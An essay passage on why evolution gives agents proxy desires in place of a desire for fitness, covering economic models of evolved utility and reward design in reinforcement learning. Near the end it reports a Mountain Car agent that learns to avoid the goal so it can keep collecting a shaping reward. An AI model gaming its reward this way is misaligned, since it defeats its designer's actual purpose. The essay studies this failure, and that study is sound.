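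Animals need shortcuts because it is hard to work out which actions will lead to offspring, but a shortcut doesn't have to be a desire. An agent that wanted only descendants could follow the rule "eat sweet things" and drop it on learning that sugar was ruining its health, while someone who likes sweetness would go on liking it. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky says that chocolate still tastes good to him even though he knows it is bad for him, and that he would be happy for somebody to redesign either the chocolate or his biochemistry.

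An animal that wanted only offspring, and used sweetness just as a rule for choosing food, would have to keep checking whether the rule still worked. If the food supply stays much the same for thousands of generations, the animal finds nothing wrong with the rule, and one that simply likes sugar does better because it avoids the effort of checking. Checking is worth the effort when the food supply changes within a lifetime.

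A designer with foresight faces the same difficulties. Even if she could give an agent her ultimate purpose, she might add some direct desires for decisions that come up often or leave no time to think. Economists have modelled this choice formally, with Nature as the designer. The case for direct desires gets weaker as the agent reasons better and its surroundings change faster, so it applies more to a dragonfly than to the accountant.

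### Nothing in the body stands for fitness

It would also be hard for a genome to specify fitness as the thing to want. Genes can build a receptor that responds to sugar and connect it to the brain's reward system, but there is no receptor for great-grandchildren. A student who learns about inclusive fitness at university stores the idea in connections that form as she studies. Those connections differ somewhat from person to person, so genes have no fixed place to attach a desire to.

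Alex Turner, commenting on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, thinks evolution can't directly adjust high-level features of thought, such as how readily a person will cheat when certain resources and partners are available. He adds that "fitness" is an ambiguous target, because our ancestors' history is equally consistent with a goal of spreading DNA and a goal of spreading the same information in any form.

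This explanation is incomplete, because people come to want things they had to learn about, such as a doctorate or a seat in parliament. Genes must have some indirect way to influence such desires. But the explanation still makes a precise desire for fitness much less likely than a rough desire for children, whom parents can at least see and hear.

A designer who shares a language with the agent can specify a goal more easily. The accountant knows what a bridge is, so the designer can describe the goal to her in a sentence. But she could understand the sentence perfectly and not care, so the designer also needs some way to make her want the goal. Foresight doesn't remove the difficulty with the newborn, because the newborn has no idea of the goal for the designer to act on.

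### People who understand fitness

Biology students know what inclusive fitness is, which their ancestors did not, and they can plan thirty years ahead. Yet nearly all of them still want the same things they wanted before they learned about it. Yudkowsky imagines them asking "Where's the fun in that?" when they consider a life devoted to fitness.

Gwern uses sperm donation to show how much fitness people pass up. Some donors have hundreds of children and are unusual only in how much they want them. In an online discussion of his argument, one participant estimated that each donation costs about $125 and that the chance of pregnancy is roughly 10% per cycle, or around $1,250 per pregnancy, with no child to bring up afterwards. Very few men donate at that price, though a man whose only final goal was fitness would consider it a great bargain.

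Soares tests the same point with two imaginary offers. In the first, someone would remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and replace it with a mechanism that finds safe, well-stocked places to live more efficiently. If you worry that this would put off potential partners, they would also make you more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. In the second, they would kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness maximiser would accept both offers, but Soares expects most people to find the second abhorrent.

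These are thought experiments, but the students' indifference is real. It shows that a person can learn exactly what her desires evolved to do without coming to want that result. The knowledge does change her choice of means. Couples can use the facts about ovulation to conceive or to avoid conceiving, depending on whether they want a baby. The biology student has the knowledge but no new desire, which is the opposite of the accountant's position.

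Knowledge may sometimes change values. Replying to Soares, Alex Flint describes people who start adult life mistakenly believing that they ultimately value money, and who by old age act much more as if they do. Stanovich hopes that people who understand their origins will decide to put their own aims ahead of their genes' interests, which he calls the robot's rebellion. Flint offers an impression, not a study, and Stanovich is recommending a reform. If both are right, though, people's beliefs about their own values can slowly change those values.

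The students are also a biased test, because they already have friends, tastes and perhaps children when they first hear about fitness, and they judge the new goal by how well it would serve what they already care about. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals predicts that they will turn it down. Their refusal is weak evidence of what they would have wanted if they had somehow understood fitness before they cared about anything else.

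### Do people maximise fitness after all?

Some critics reject the premise of the puzzle. Soares claims only that people regularly give up some fitness for other things, such as art and good food, and he hopes this is uncontroversial. He concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise a person's fitness dramatically, because evolution would probably have found it already.

Soares's critics also point out that humans vastly outnumber the other apes, that kings and nobles schemed for centuries to continue their bloodlines, and that contraception can increase fitness, because a child born at a bad time may leave a family with fewer survivors. Population size is weak evidence of what anyone wants, since wheat has also spread over much of the world without wanting anything. The nobles are a better example, but many of them cared about titles and lawful heirs, while a fitness maximiser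 would have valued his illegitimate children just as much. Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving children who gave up their DNA and moved to silicon. If they wouldn't, they love the children rather than the genes.

Anthropologists and biologists sometimes model people as fitness maximisers, with some success. Kim Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* describes human behavioural ecology, a field that tries to show that puzzling customs, such as apparently wasteful food taboos, make sense given people's options and the downsides of each. Economists have a similar model in which people maximise their wealth. Its defenders use it to describe how people reliably behave in familiar and important situations, not how their minds do the calculation. If the fitness model is also taken to describe only behaviour, it could be accurate for foragers even if none of them had ever wanted fitness.

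Sterelny suggests that the biologists' model suits earlier societies better and the economists' model suits later ones. Foragers plan over hours, days or perhaps a week, while people today pay into pensions for decades. His suggestion fits the explanations above fairly well, because ready-made desires can produce nearly the same behaviour as a desire for fitness as long as life stays close to the conditions in which they evolved.

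Kaj Sotala, who writes on LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that fitness was never a target, only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. In his example, a breeder who wants pale moths starts with 100 moths: 36 pale, 48 intermediate and 16 dark. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, so there are 120 copies of the pale version and 80 of the dark. The breeder mates all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each moth that mates passes on 100 copies of the gene. The next generation therefore has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the pale version is 5,400 ÷ 120, or 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600 ÷ 80, or 32.5. The breeder was trying to get pale moths, not high fitness, and the two numbers measure how strongly she favoured them.

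In nature, selection comes from things like birds and soot instead of a breeder, and the trait it favours changes. Pale moths did better in clean English woods, dark ones did better once factories had blackened the towns, and pale ones recovered when the air cleared. Selection can also lower average fitness. If a bush evolves a trunk, it shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and spend energy growing wood instead of fruit.

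Sotala concludes that humans still pursue the many things that selection favoured in them. He doesn't think contraception marks a sharp break, because some forager societies limited family size by infanticide long before it existed, and family size has always varied with the economic value of children. In a 2022 survey he cites, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. Gwern replies that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, since the mother has already been through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. He is right about that, and modern birth rates are far below those of foragers, but it does not follow that people have lost a desire for fitness they once had.

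Sotala's critics also object that "selection for pale moths in clean woods and dark moths in sooty ones" and "selection for fitness" may be two descriptions of the same process. That seems correct, and it means we can't use the moths to settle whether fitness was the real target. Both sides can agree that no ancestor had fitness as a final goal, and that selection acted on hunger, jealousy, parental love and much else. They disagree about whether to call the result a failure.

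The answer matters little for evolution, which has no intentions, but it matters more for a human designer, who starts with a purpose and can compare the agent with it. If she wants a bridge, she can try to make the agent want the bridge, or she can make it like strong arches, keeping its feet dry and reaching the far bank, and hope that these likings lead it to build one.

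## Can well-chosen values make up for what an agent does not know?

Well-chosen values can partly make up for knowledge that the designer has and the agent lacks. A designer who can set the accountant's values but can't tell her about scour could still give her a strong liking for deep foundations. She would then dig deep without knowing why, and her bridge would stand up as well as if she had known about scour.

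Economists have studied how far well-chosen values can make up for missing knowledge. Their models treat natural selection as a designer, called Nature, and ask which desires it would give an agent to maximize the agent's number of offspring. The agent then makes its own decisions, using whatever it can find out about its surroundings.

### Correcting a bad estimate

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, describe an agent that makes a single choice, whether to accept or reject some food it comes across. It lives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts the food and probability q if it rejects it. Eating usually helps, but a jealous rival may be standing over the food, so p is sometimes lower than q. An agent that knew both probabilities would do best to accept whenever p is higher than q.

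The agent doesn't know p or q. It gets a separate signal about each and turns these into estimates, p′ and q′. It must use the same rule for both signals. If its signal about rivals is reliable and its signal about famine is worthless, it should trust the first and ignore the second, but it has no built-in knowledge of which signal is reliable.

Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Nature can also attach a utility y to the act of eating, which the agent enjoys whether or not it goes on to succeed. The expected utility of accepting is then p′(1 + y) + (1 − p′)y, which comes to p′ + y, while the expected utility of rejecting is q′. If δ stands for the estimated difference p′ − q′, the agent accepts when

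y + δ > 0

With y at 0, the agent cares only about success. With y at 0.2, it eats unless it expects eating to lower its chance of success by 20 percentage points or more.

An agent that reads its signals correctly doesn't need the push. When such an agent thinks eating and refusing are equally good, they really are equally good on average, and a liking for food would only make it eat when it shouldn't. So y = 0 is best. But suppose that whenever the agent thinks the two are equal, eating is in fact better on average. Nature should then raise y until the agent is undecided exactly where the true average difference is zero:

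E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

For y = 0 to be best, the agent needs to be right only at the point where it is undecided. It could exaggerate large benefits and large dangers and still meet this condition. An agent that misreads its signals would meet it only by coincidence, because its mistaken refusals and mistaken acceptances would have to balance exactly at that point. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore say that y = 0 is best if, and "generically only if", the agent processes its information flawlessly.

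In one example, p can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent sees it perfectly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent believes a signal about it that is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. With y = 0, the agent succeeds 50% of the time, which is no better than always eating. The best y is 1/3, which raises its success rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time, so a well-chosen liking recovers a little under half of what the agent loses through ignorance. A fixed push towards eating can't stop the noise from swaying the agent's decisions.

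Selection could instead improve the agent's rule for reading signals. In this example, some rules would make y = 0 best for one value of q, but no single rule suits an agent that meets many kinds of situation, each with its own q. Beliefs are also harder to evolve than likings. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the reasons. A brain born with knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take far more trial and error to evolve. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a fairly complete account of basic grammar would fit in a couple of dozen pages, while even our present knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

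### How strong a liking should be

In this model, an agent does not need to enjoy an act, even a vital one, if it understands what the act leads to. For example, an agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex does not need to like courtship.

The push should be strong where the agent's own judgement is uninformative. Suppose that when the agent estimates the difference at δ, the true difference averages a + bδ. The number b measures how informative the estimate is, and the best y is a/b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, y should be 0.2. If b falls to 0.1, y should be 1, and the agent will accept whatever its estimate, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as a real case. People have some control over it but can't bear to go without blinking for more than a few seconds, and they are unlikely to have reliable information that waiting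 longer is a good idea.

The same agent can be well informed in one setting and badly informed in another. A hunter can judge the day's dangers quite well, but even a long run of good years doesn't tell him whether there will be a famine next year. So Nature should mostly trust his judgment about whether to hunt, and push him harder to eat meat that is already in front of him. In a numerical example, the best push is 1/8 where the agent is better informed and 3/8 where he is worse informed. Nature can produce both by making eating worth 1/8 and attaching a displeasure of 1/4 to leaving visible food uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people put the cashews back in the cupboard before dinner. On their account, temptation is a useful part of the design, even though it feels like a defect to the person tempted.

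Some fears can be explained by how they make up for missing knowledge. Suppose that each crossing of a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and is otherwise harmless. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe and crosses it every day has about a one in three chance of surviving three years, and he gets no warning. A poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 eaters is more dangerous per meal, but it makes all the others ill, so they learn to stop. An inborn fear is worth more in the swamp, because people can learn about the mushroom from experience, but the snakes are likely to kill them before they learn.

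### Passing on what the designer knows

Values can sometimes make up for all of an agent's ignorance. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft by Rayo and Robson (2012), sets out conditions under which this happens. Nature has information s, which has held true over a very long time, such as the fact that fatty food is a good source of energy. The agent has local information t, such as where the prey is today. The best act depends on both, and Nature cannot convey s to the agent.

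If the agent already knows s, Nature can simply make it want offspring. If the agent's utility can vary with t, and so with every local detail, Nature can make it enjoy only the best act in each circumstance, which turns it into an automaton that never has to work anything out. If both conditions hold, either method works.

Rayo and Robson don't think people fit any of these three cases. Nobody is born knowing that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children, though people seem to like the smell of a partner whose immune system is compatible with theirs. Our tastes respond to circumstances to some extent (a hot drink is nicer when we are cold), but they don't adjust to everything we learn. The remaining case is an agent that doesn't know s and whose utility doesn't depend on t.

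They prove that Nature can still get this agent to choose the best act, whatever the value of t, by giving it a utility equal to fitness plus a term that depends only on the act and s. The proof assumes that higher signals indicate a higher state of the world, that a higher state makes more of the act worthwhile, and that the act has diminishing returns. Setting utility equal to fitness alone does not achieve this, except by coincidence.

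Suppose a marmot has to put on fat before it hibernates. Let σ be how much harder than normal the winter will be, and x the amount of extra fat the marmot puts on. Too little or too much fat is dangerous, so its fitness is −(x − σ)². Before any evidence, σ has mean 0 and precision 1 (precision is one divided by the variance). Nature's signal s comes from thousands of years of winters in the marmot's valley, and the marmot's signal t comes from this autumn's weather. Each signal equals σ plus an independent error with precision 1.

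When losses are squared like this, the best x is the average value of σ given the evidence. With normally distributed quantities, that average weights each source by its precision:

(1 × 0 + 1 × s + 1 × t) / 3 = (s + t)/3

The marmot has only t, so it expects σ to be t/2. If it cares only about fitness, it will choose x = t/2. Now let Nature add sx − x²/2 to its utility. Leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on x, the marmot's expected utility is

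−(x − t/2)² + sx − x²/2

The slope of this is −2(x − t/2) + s − x, or s + t − 3x. It reaches zero at x = (s + t)/3, which is the best choice.

If s is 6 and t is 3, a marmot that cares only about fitness puts on 1.5 units of extra fat, while one with the added term puts on 3, which is the right amount. If the autumn looks milder and t is 0, the second marmot puts on 2. Its values reflect the valley's history, but it still responds to this year's weather. Over many winters its average loss is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the marmot that cares only about fitness. Even a marmot that knew both signals could do no better than 1/3.

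Yet the second marmot knows no more about winters than the first. When t is 3, it also expects a severity of 1.5. It puts on 3 units because it likes being fat. Apart from a constant, the added term is −(x − 6)²/2, which favors being close to 6 units overweight. A marmot that knew the valley's history could also use it to decide how deep to dig its burrow, but this one would need a separate liking for deep burrows. Similarly, the accountant who loves deep foundations couldn't warn anyone else about scour.

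The result also requires a good deal of competence from the agent. The marmot must interpret its own signal correctly and know how fat and cold together affect it. It doesn't have to think about offspring, because Rayo and Robson note that Nature could define the utility over the act and the state of the world, so the marmot could just want its fat to suit the winter. But it still has to estimate how hard the winter will be and be able to find the food. The added term stands in only for s. Values do better here than in the example where the agent believes a meaningless signal, partly because the marmot makes no mistakes with the information it has, and partly because its liking varies with the amount of fat instead of being a flat bonus for eating.

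How strongly a liking should influence the agent's choices depends on how precise Nature's information is compared with the agent's. If the prior is uninformative and Nature's signal carries a share λ of the total precision, the added term is −(x − s)² multiplied by λ/(1 − λ). The multiplier is 9 when λ is 0.9 and 1/9 when λ is 0.1. Rayo and Robson use this to explain why a hiker on Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, even though Rayo and Robson judge the rivers to be the greater danger overall. A hiker seldom has a good reason to walk up to a polar bear but often has one to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave rivers to the hiker's judgement. They offer this as an anecdote, and it isn't evidence that the fear evolved this way.

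### Too few children to learn from

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that an agent that started out wanting only offspring would have too few of them to learn what is good for it by watching how many it has. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An agent tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to B, the worse option, a third of the time.

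An agent born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. It averages 5/3 offspring, while the one that experiments averages 14/9 once it has committed. Over 20 generations, even this small difference would give the first type nearly four times as many descendants as the second. The inborn preference reflects the experience of a huge number of ancestors, which is more evidence than any individual could collect in one lifetime.

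Robson compares utility to the scores a chess program such as Deep Blue gives to the pieces and their positions. The program can look only a few moves ahead, so it needs a way to judge positions before the game is over. The scores could come from an analysis of many complete games, which would let the program use the results of those games to judge positions in a new one.

Robson thinks Nature would set an animal's values but wouldn't also dictate its behaviour, because the animal will meet situations its ancestors never met. Stanovich gives much the same reason for his long leash. Robson and Robalino imagine a forager that can look for several foods in several places. How a mixed diet affects the number of offspring stays the same for a very long time, so selection can build that into the forager's tastes. Which hillside has berries this year changes too quickly for selection to follow,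 but the forager can find out by looking.

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) gives a more formal version using a "two-armed bandit", a problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two gambles without knowing the odds of either. If the agent's utility function is based on the expected rate of offspring, it can adapt to any odds with a simple rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probability. Conversely, Robson proves that any rule that does as well as possible for all odds must make the agent behave as if it had exactly that utility function.

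Inborn utilities also need fewer instructions than inborn choices. For 100 foods, specifying the better food in every possible pair takes 4,950 instructions, while giving each food a utility takes 100, plus the ability to compare utilities.

### Would real animals fit the models?

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen doubts that anything like this happened. He criticises Robson's 2001 and 2002 papers, though several of his points also apply to the other models. He objects that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors ever faced a two-armed bandit or competed with automata whose genes dictated each choice. He also sees no reason to assume that inborn behaviour must store its choices pair by pair, and without that assumption the saving in instructions disappears.

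Vromen's most important objection is that the agent must already have certain abilities, including memory. Under Robson's rule of thumb, the agent tries the two gambles in turn, keeps a running total of the difference in payoffs, and commits to one when the difference is large enough. An animal with less memory might stay with a gamble if the last result was satisfying and switch if it wasn't, and it could go on switching forever. It would not do well, even with the right utility function. Vromen concludes that Robson has really shown the advantage of being clever.

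Some evidence suggests that modest brains can manage the task. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success and came within 5% of the best possible payoff. But Vromen is still right that evolved values help an agent only if it can work out how to pursue them, and in all these models the economists assume that it can.

Vromen also thinks the economists leave out a third possibility. Besides automata and all-purpose reasoners, there could be animals with many special-purpose mechanisms, each responding to a particular kind of situation and making some things easy to learn and others hard. Rayo and Robson themselves mention that monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly come to fear them if they see another monkey frightened by one, and that it is much harder to teach them to fear flowers the same way. This fits Vromen's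 suggestion, since the inherited knowledge seems to lie in what a monkey readily learns to fear. A utility function fixed at birth doesn't describe this very well, though it may be a fair approximation for an adult monkey.

One later finding gives the economists some support. Robson's converse result shows only that a successful agent behaves as if it had a certain utility function, and Vromen objects that a creature with wholly inborn responses could behave that way too. Robson and Samuelson have since argued that utility is "substantive", meaning that it exists as measurable activity in the brain and drives choices. In support, Robson and Robalino cite a 2014 experiment in which researchers used two monkeys' choices between gambles to estimate their utility for different amounts of juice. When the monkeys then received juice unexpectedly, the firing rates of their dopamine neurons closely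 matched those utilities. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from two monkeys and one drink, and it can't show where the monkeys' tastes came from, but it suggests that utility can be more than an economist's summary of behaviour.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that likings fill the gap between an agent's predictions and the truth. They deny that this makes the strength of a liking unrelated to how good the act is, a view they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels. In their computer simulations, the correlation between utility and fitness could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which way the agents' predictions were wrong. The correlations they tabulate were all tiny, at most about 0.013 in either direction. Part of their criticism also targets a claim that Samuelson and Swinkels don't make, since the 2006 paper says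 that acts with large expected benefits will tend to have large utilities. Their better objection is that the agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model judges each situation only from what it perceives at the time, whereas real animals remember, and an animal that learns from experience has less prediction error for its likings to correct.

### When the world changes

The marmot's liking for fat is useful because the valley's winters are hard. Suppose the climate changes, so that the old record no longer helps predict future winters, and their severity again averages 0 with a precision of 1. The marmots' tastes are still suited to s = 6. A marmot that wanted only fitness would lose 1/2 on average, as before, but one with the inherited taste would now lose about 4.6.

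Better information wouldn't solve this, just as it doesn't stop chocolate from tasting good. If the marmot knew for certain that σ would be 0, it would still put on 2 units of extra fat, because at that point its wish to match its fat to the winter balances its wish to be fat. Samuelson and Swinkels's human example is the desire to put on 20 pounds before winter. Rayo and Robson likewise accept that their mechanism may no longer be the best one in modern conditions, and mention contraception in particular.

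This is compatible with Robson's claim that utility functions evolved to deal with novelty, because the two claims are about different kinds of novelty. A liking for sweetness helps an animal that finds a new fruit, but not one that finds saccharin. Such values leave the agent flexible about means, as long as whatever made the ends worth having stays the same.

Learning can make the marmot less fit even if the winters never change. Suppose the marmot with s = 6 and t = 3 learns the history of its valley. It correctly expects a severity of 3, but it still likes being fat, so it in effect counts the same evidence twice and puts on 4 units. Averaged over all possible signals, learning s raises its loss from 0.33 to about 0.41. Good's theorem still holds, because the information raises the marmot's expected utility, but it lowers the marmot's fitness, which is what the designer cared about. A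 designer who uses values to make up for an agent's ignorance therefore has to expect the agent to stay ignorant, or be ready to change its values as it learns.

A sufficiently reflective agent could avoid the double counting by treating its preferences as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels recommend this when gut feeling and deliberation disagree. For example, some foods that pregnant women come to dislike contain toxins that can reach the fetus, and the dislike was a useful warning long before anyone knew the reason. But the agent must also judge which of its preferences are out of date, which requires knowing quite a lot about where they came from.

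Values could also adjust by themselves. Robson and Robalino describe a model in which an agent can tell two outcomes apart only if they fall on different sides of some threshold. With nine thresholds placed so that a tenth of outcomes falls into each gap, the agent picks the worse of two outcomes 5% of the time. If conditions improve so much that every outcome lands above the top threshold, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. A simple rule that narrows whichever gap the latest outcome fell into gradually moves the thresholds to where the agent needs them. This helps the agent keep telling outcomes apart as conditions change, but it doesn't alter which outcomes the agent prefers. A marmot that adapted this way would get better at telling large amounts of fat apart but would still want too much of it.

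The adjustment can also produce odd preferences. In later work that Robson and Robalino summarise, Robson and Samuelson show that a rule that does well in typical conditions could lead people to prefer an income that varies over time to a comparable steady one. The result comes from a special setting and depends on the particular rule, but it is another case of a mechanism that suits ordinary conditions and misleads the agent outside them.

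Evolution can't convey facts to a marmot, so it has to rely on the marmot's likings. The accountant's designer may be able to talk to her, and could then tell her about scour, the erosion of the riverbed around a bridge's foundations, and make her want only the bridge. If she surveyed the river and found solid granite under it, she would build on the rock and save money. If she had only a love of deep foundations to guide her, she would start drilling even though the granite made it unnecessary.

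## Is rewarding the result enough to produce the skill?

A designer who can't teach an agent engineering could reward it for each bridge it finishes and leave it to work out how to build them. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, such as perception, memory and language. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them, so nobody needs to reward it separately for seeing or remembering.

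This is a good reason to think that an agent which collects the most reward will have these abilities, but a weaker one to think that an agent without them will acquire them. Silver and colleagues also make no guarantee about how much experience acquiring them would take.

### A lock with 20 turns

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct turns, each to the left or the right, and silently resets after any wrong one. An agent that turns at random gets each turn right half the time, so on average one attempt in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) succeeds. Most attempts end after a turn or two, so at one turn per second the agent would take about 24 days on average to open the lock. A lock with 40 turns would take it about 70,000 years.

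A bigger prize would make no difference, because a reinforcement learner changes its behaviour in response to rewards it has received, and it receives none until the lock first opens. Researchers call this an exploration problem, because the agent has to come across a success before it can learn from one. A pupil offered money for good marks may be similarly stuck if she doesn't know how to study.

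Information helps much more. If the prize stays the same but the lock clicks after every correct turn, and the agent knows what a click means, it learns from each mistake which way to turn at that point. It can make at most 20 mistakes, so it will open the lock by its 21st attempt. Existing habits help too. For the same prize, an agent that already turns the right way 60% of the time succeeds once in about 27,000 attempts, and one that does so 90% of the time succeeds once in about eight.

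### Choosing a reward to suit the learner

A designer who can't give the agent information may still be able to reward something other than the result. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward for a particular learner as the one that makes it do best by the designer's own measure:

r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of reward functions the designer could give the agent. For each one, the designer places the agent in an environment drawn from those it might meet and records its whole life as a history, h. F(h) is the designer's score for that life, such as the number of worms a bird ate. The best reward function, r*, produces the highest average score across environments and lives.

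The agent tries to maximise r, while the designer judges the agent by F. R includes a reward for exactly what F counts, so the best reward in R can't do worse on average than the designer's own goal. The economists' models of Nature had much the same structure, but here researchers can run the agents on a computer and count the worms. Agents that plan do so to maximise their reward function, so choosing their reward comes closer to choosing their values than it does with the neural networks Turner wrote about.

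*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tests the idea on a simulated bird. The bird lives in a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

In Sorg and colleagues' second experiment, the bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It can plan any number of steps ahead, but it assumes that its current observation contains everything relevant, so its plans ignore which corridors it has just checked. They ran each version of the bird 200 times for 200,000 steps and averaged the results. The last column uses those averages to calculate the number of worms in a run.

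| Version of the bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | about 23,000 |

The unbounded bird keeps track of where it has looked since its last meal. The bird that shares the designer's goal does about 700 times worse than one with no goal.

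The bird does so badly because of what it learns from its first meal. Before that, its world model contains no rewards, so all its options look equally good and it wanders at random until it finds a worm. It then plans to return to the place where it found the worm. But the next worm is always in a different corridor, and none can appear in the first one until the bird has eaten elsewhere. Singh and colleagues, who report the same experiment with lives of 10,000 steps, describe the world model as "hallucinating" food where the bird has found it before. Their bird ate 1.09 worms on average, so it typically found one and then got stuck. A bird that acts at random never settles on a corridor, so it keeps finding worms by chance.

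The best internal reward gives the bird 0.147 for eating, plus up to 0.989 for doing something it hasn't done lately. The second part is 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If it did so on the previous step, c is 1 and this part is zero. If it last did so 50 steps ago, it gets nearly the full amount. With this reward, the bird keeps moving through the corridors and finds worms as it goes. It predicts where food will be just as badly as before, but the reward for variety stops it from acting on the bad predictions for long.

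In Experiment 1 the bird can always see the worm, but it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reaching and eating a worm takes at most eight steps. A bird that plans three steps ahead and is seven steps from the worm finds no reward in any of its plans, so it picks one at random. Rewarding variety helps a lot, in some cases as much as letting the bird plan two steps further. The benefit disappears once the bird can plan eight steps ahead, because it can then work out the best route to every worm, and a reward for worms alone already produces the best possible behaviour by the designer's measure. A bird that can't plan at all doesn't benefit either, because it acts at random whatever the reward.

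These results are good evidence that a limited agent can do better with a goal that differs from its designer's, but weaker evidence that a designer could easily find that goal. Sorg and colleagues chose to reward variety because they had already worked out that the bird needed to explore systematically. They then set the two weights by running many simulated birds, which isn't an option for someone who has one accountant and wants one bridge.

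But a reward that works in one place may also work elsewhere. In two further experiments, the bird's world contained something its model couldn't represent properly. One world had a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and the other had a fan that blew it away from the worm. The best rewards made the bird avoid places where its predictions kept failing. In the windy world, a bird rewarded only for eating worms ate 0.0335 worms per step, while one with the reward tuned for that world ate 0.0806. The reward tuned for the dark room did nearly as well in the windy world, at 0.0782. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration, and the two worlds are very similar.

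### Learning before there is any reward

In the worm experiments, the right reward helps the bird cope with a poor model or short plans. The right reward can also lead an agent to practise a skill before the skill is useful. Singh and colleagues put a different agent in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. Unlike the bird, this agent is model-free and doesn't plan. It can open a closed box, but any food inside escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. In one version of the experiment, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and contain food for the next 10,000.

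The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent 0.5 for eating with both boxes open and 0.3 for eating with one open. It subtracted 0.05 for most steps on which the agent was hungry, but only 0.01 when a box was half open. Opening a box therefore reduced the penalty for being hungry, and the agent spent the first half of its life running back and forth to open them. When the food arrived, it had already learned the way and could collect food from both boxes. With the best reward based only on eating, the agent mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

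Some of the other rewards made the agent open boxes even more often, but then it left too little time for eating. The designer has to make practice attractive enough that the agent does it, but not so attractive that the agent prefers it to the goal it serves. An accountant who will need fifteen years to become an engineer might be helped more by enjoying calculations about beams than by wanting the bridge more, unless she enjoys the calculations so much that she never builds anything.

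### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

There is a way to reward progress that removes this danger, at least in theory. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets its ordinary reward plus

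F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where a is the action and γ the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it falls back.

Suppose the potential of the lock is the number of correct turns so far, and ignore discounting. Each correct turn brings an extra reward of 1. If the agent makes seven correct turns and then a wrong one, it loses all 7, so it can't profit by making the same easy turns over and over. With discounting, the extra rewards over n steps add up to

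γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials stay within some limit. What remains is −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore has its total changed by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best.

A good potential makes learning far easier. If φ(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from s onwards, an agent that looks only one step ahead will behave perfectly. But a designer who knows that number for every state has already solved the problem. To reward each correct turn of the lock, she has to know the combination, and she could tell it to an agent that understands language. This method, called potential-based shaping, is mainly useful when the designer has rough knowledge,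 such as how far each square is from the exit of a maze, and no other way to give it to the agent.

Designers who reward progress without this safeguard can get strange results. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) gives an example from Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car in a valley has to reach a flag on a hill. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to build speed. It loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the flag, for up to 200 steps. When the researchers added a reward for being far from the bottom of the valley, the car soon learned to climb, but then learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the attempt and the extra reward. Using the same distance as a potential fixed this but didn't help the car learn, possibly because it lost reward every time it rolled back down.

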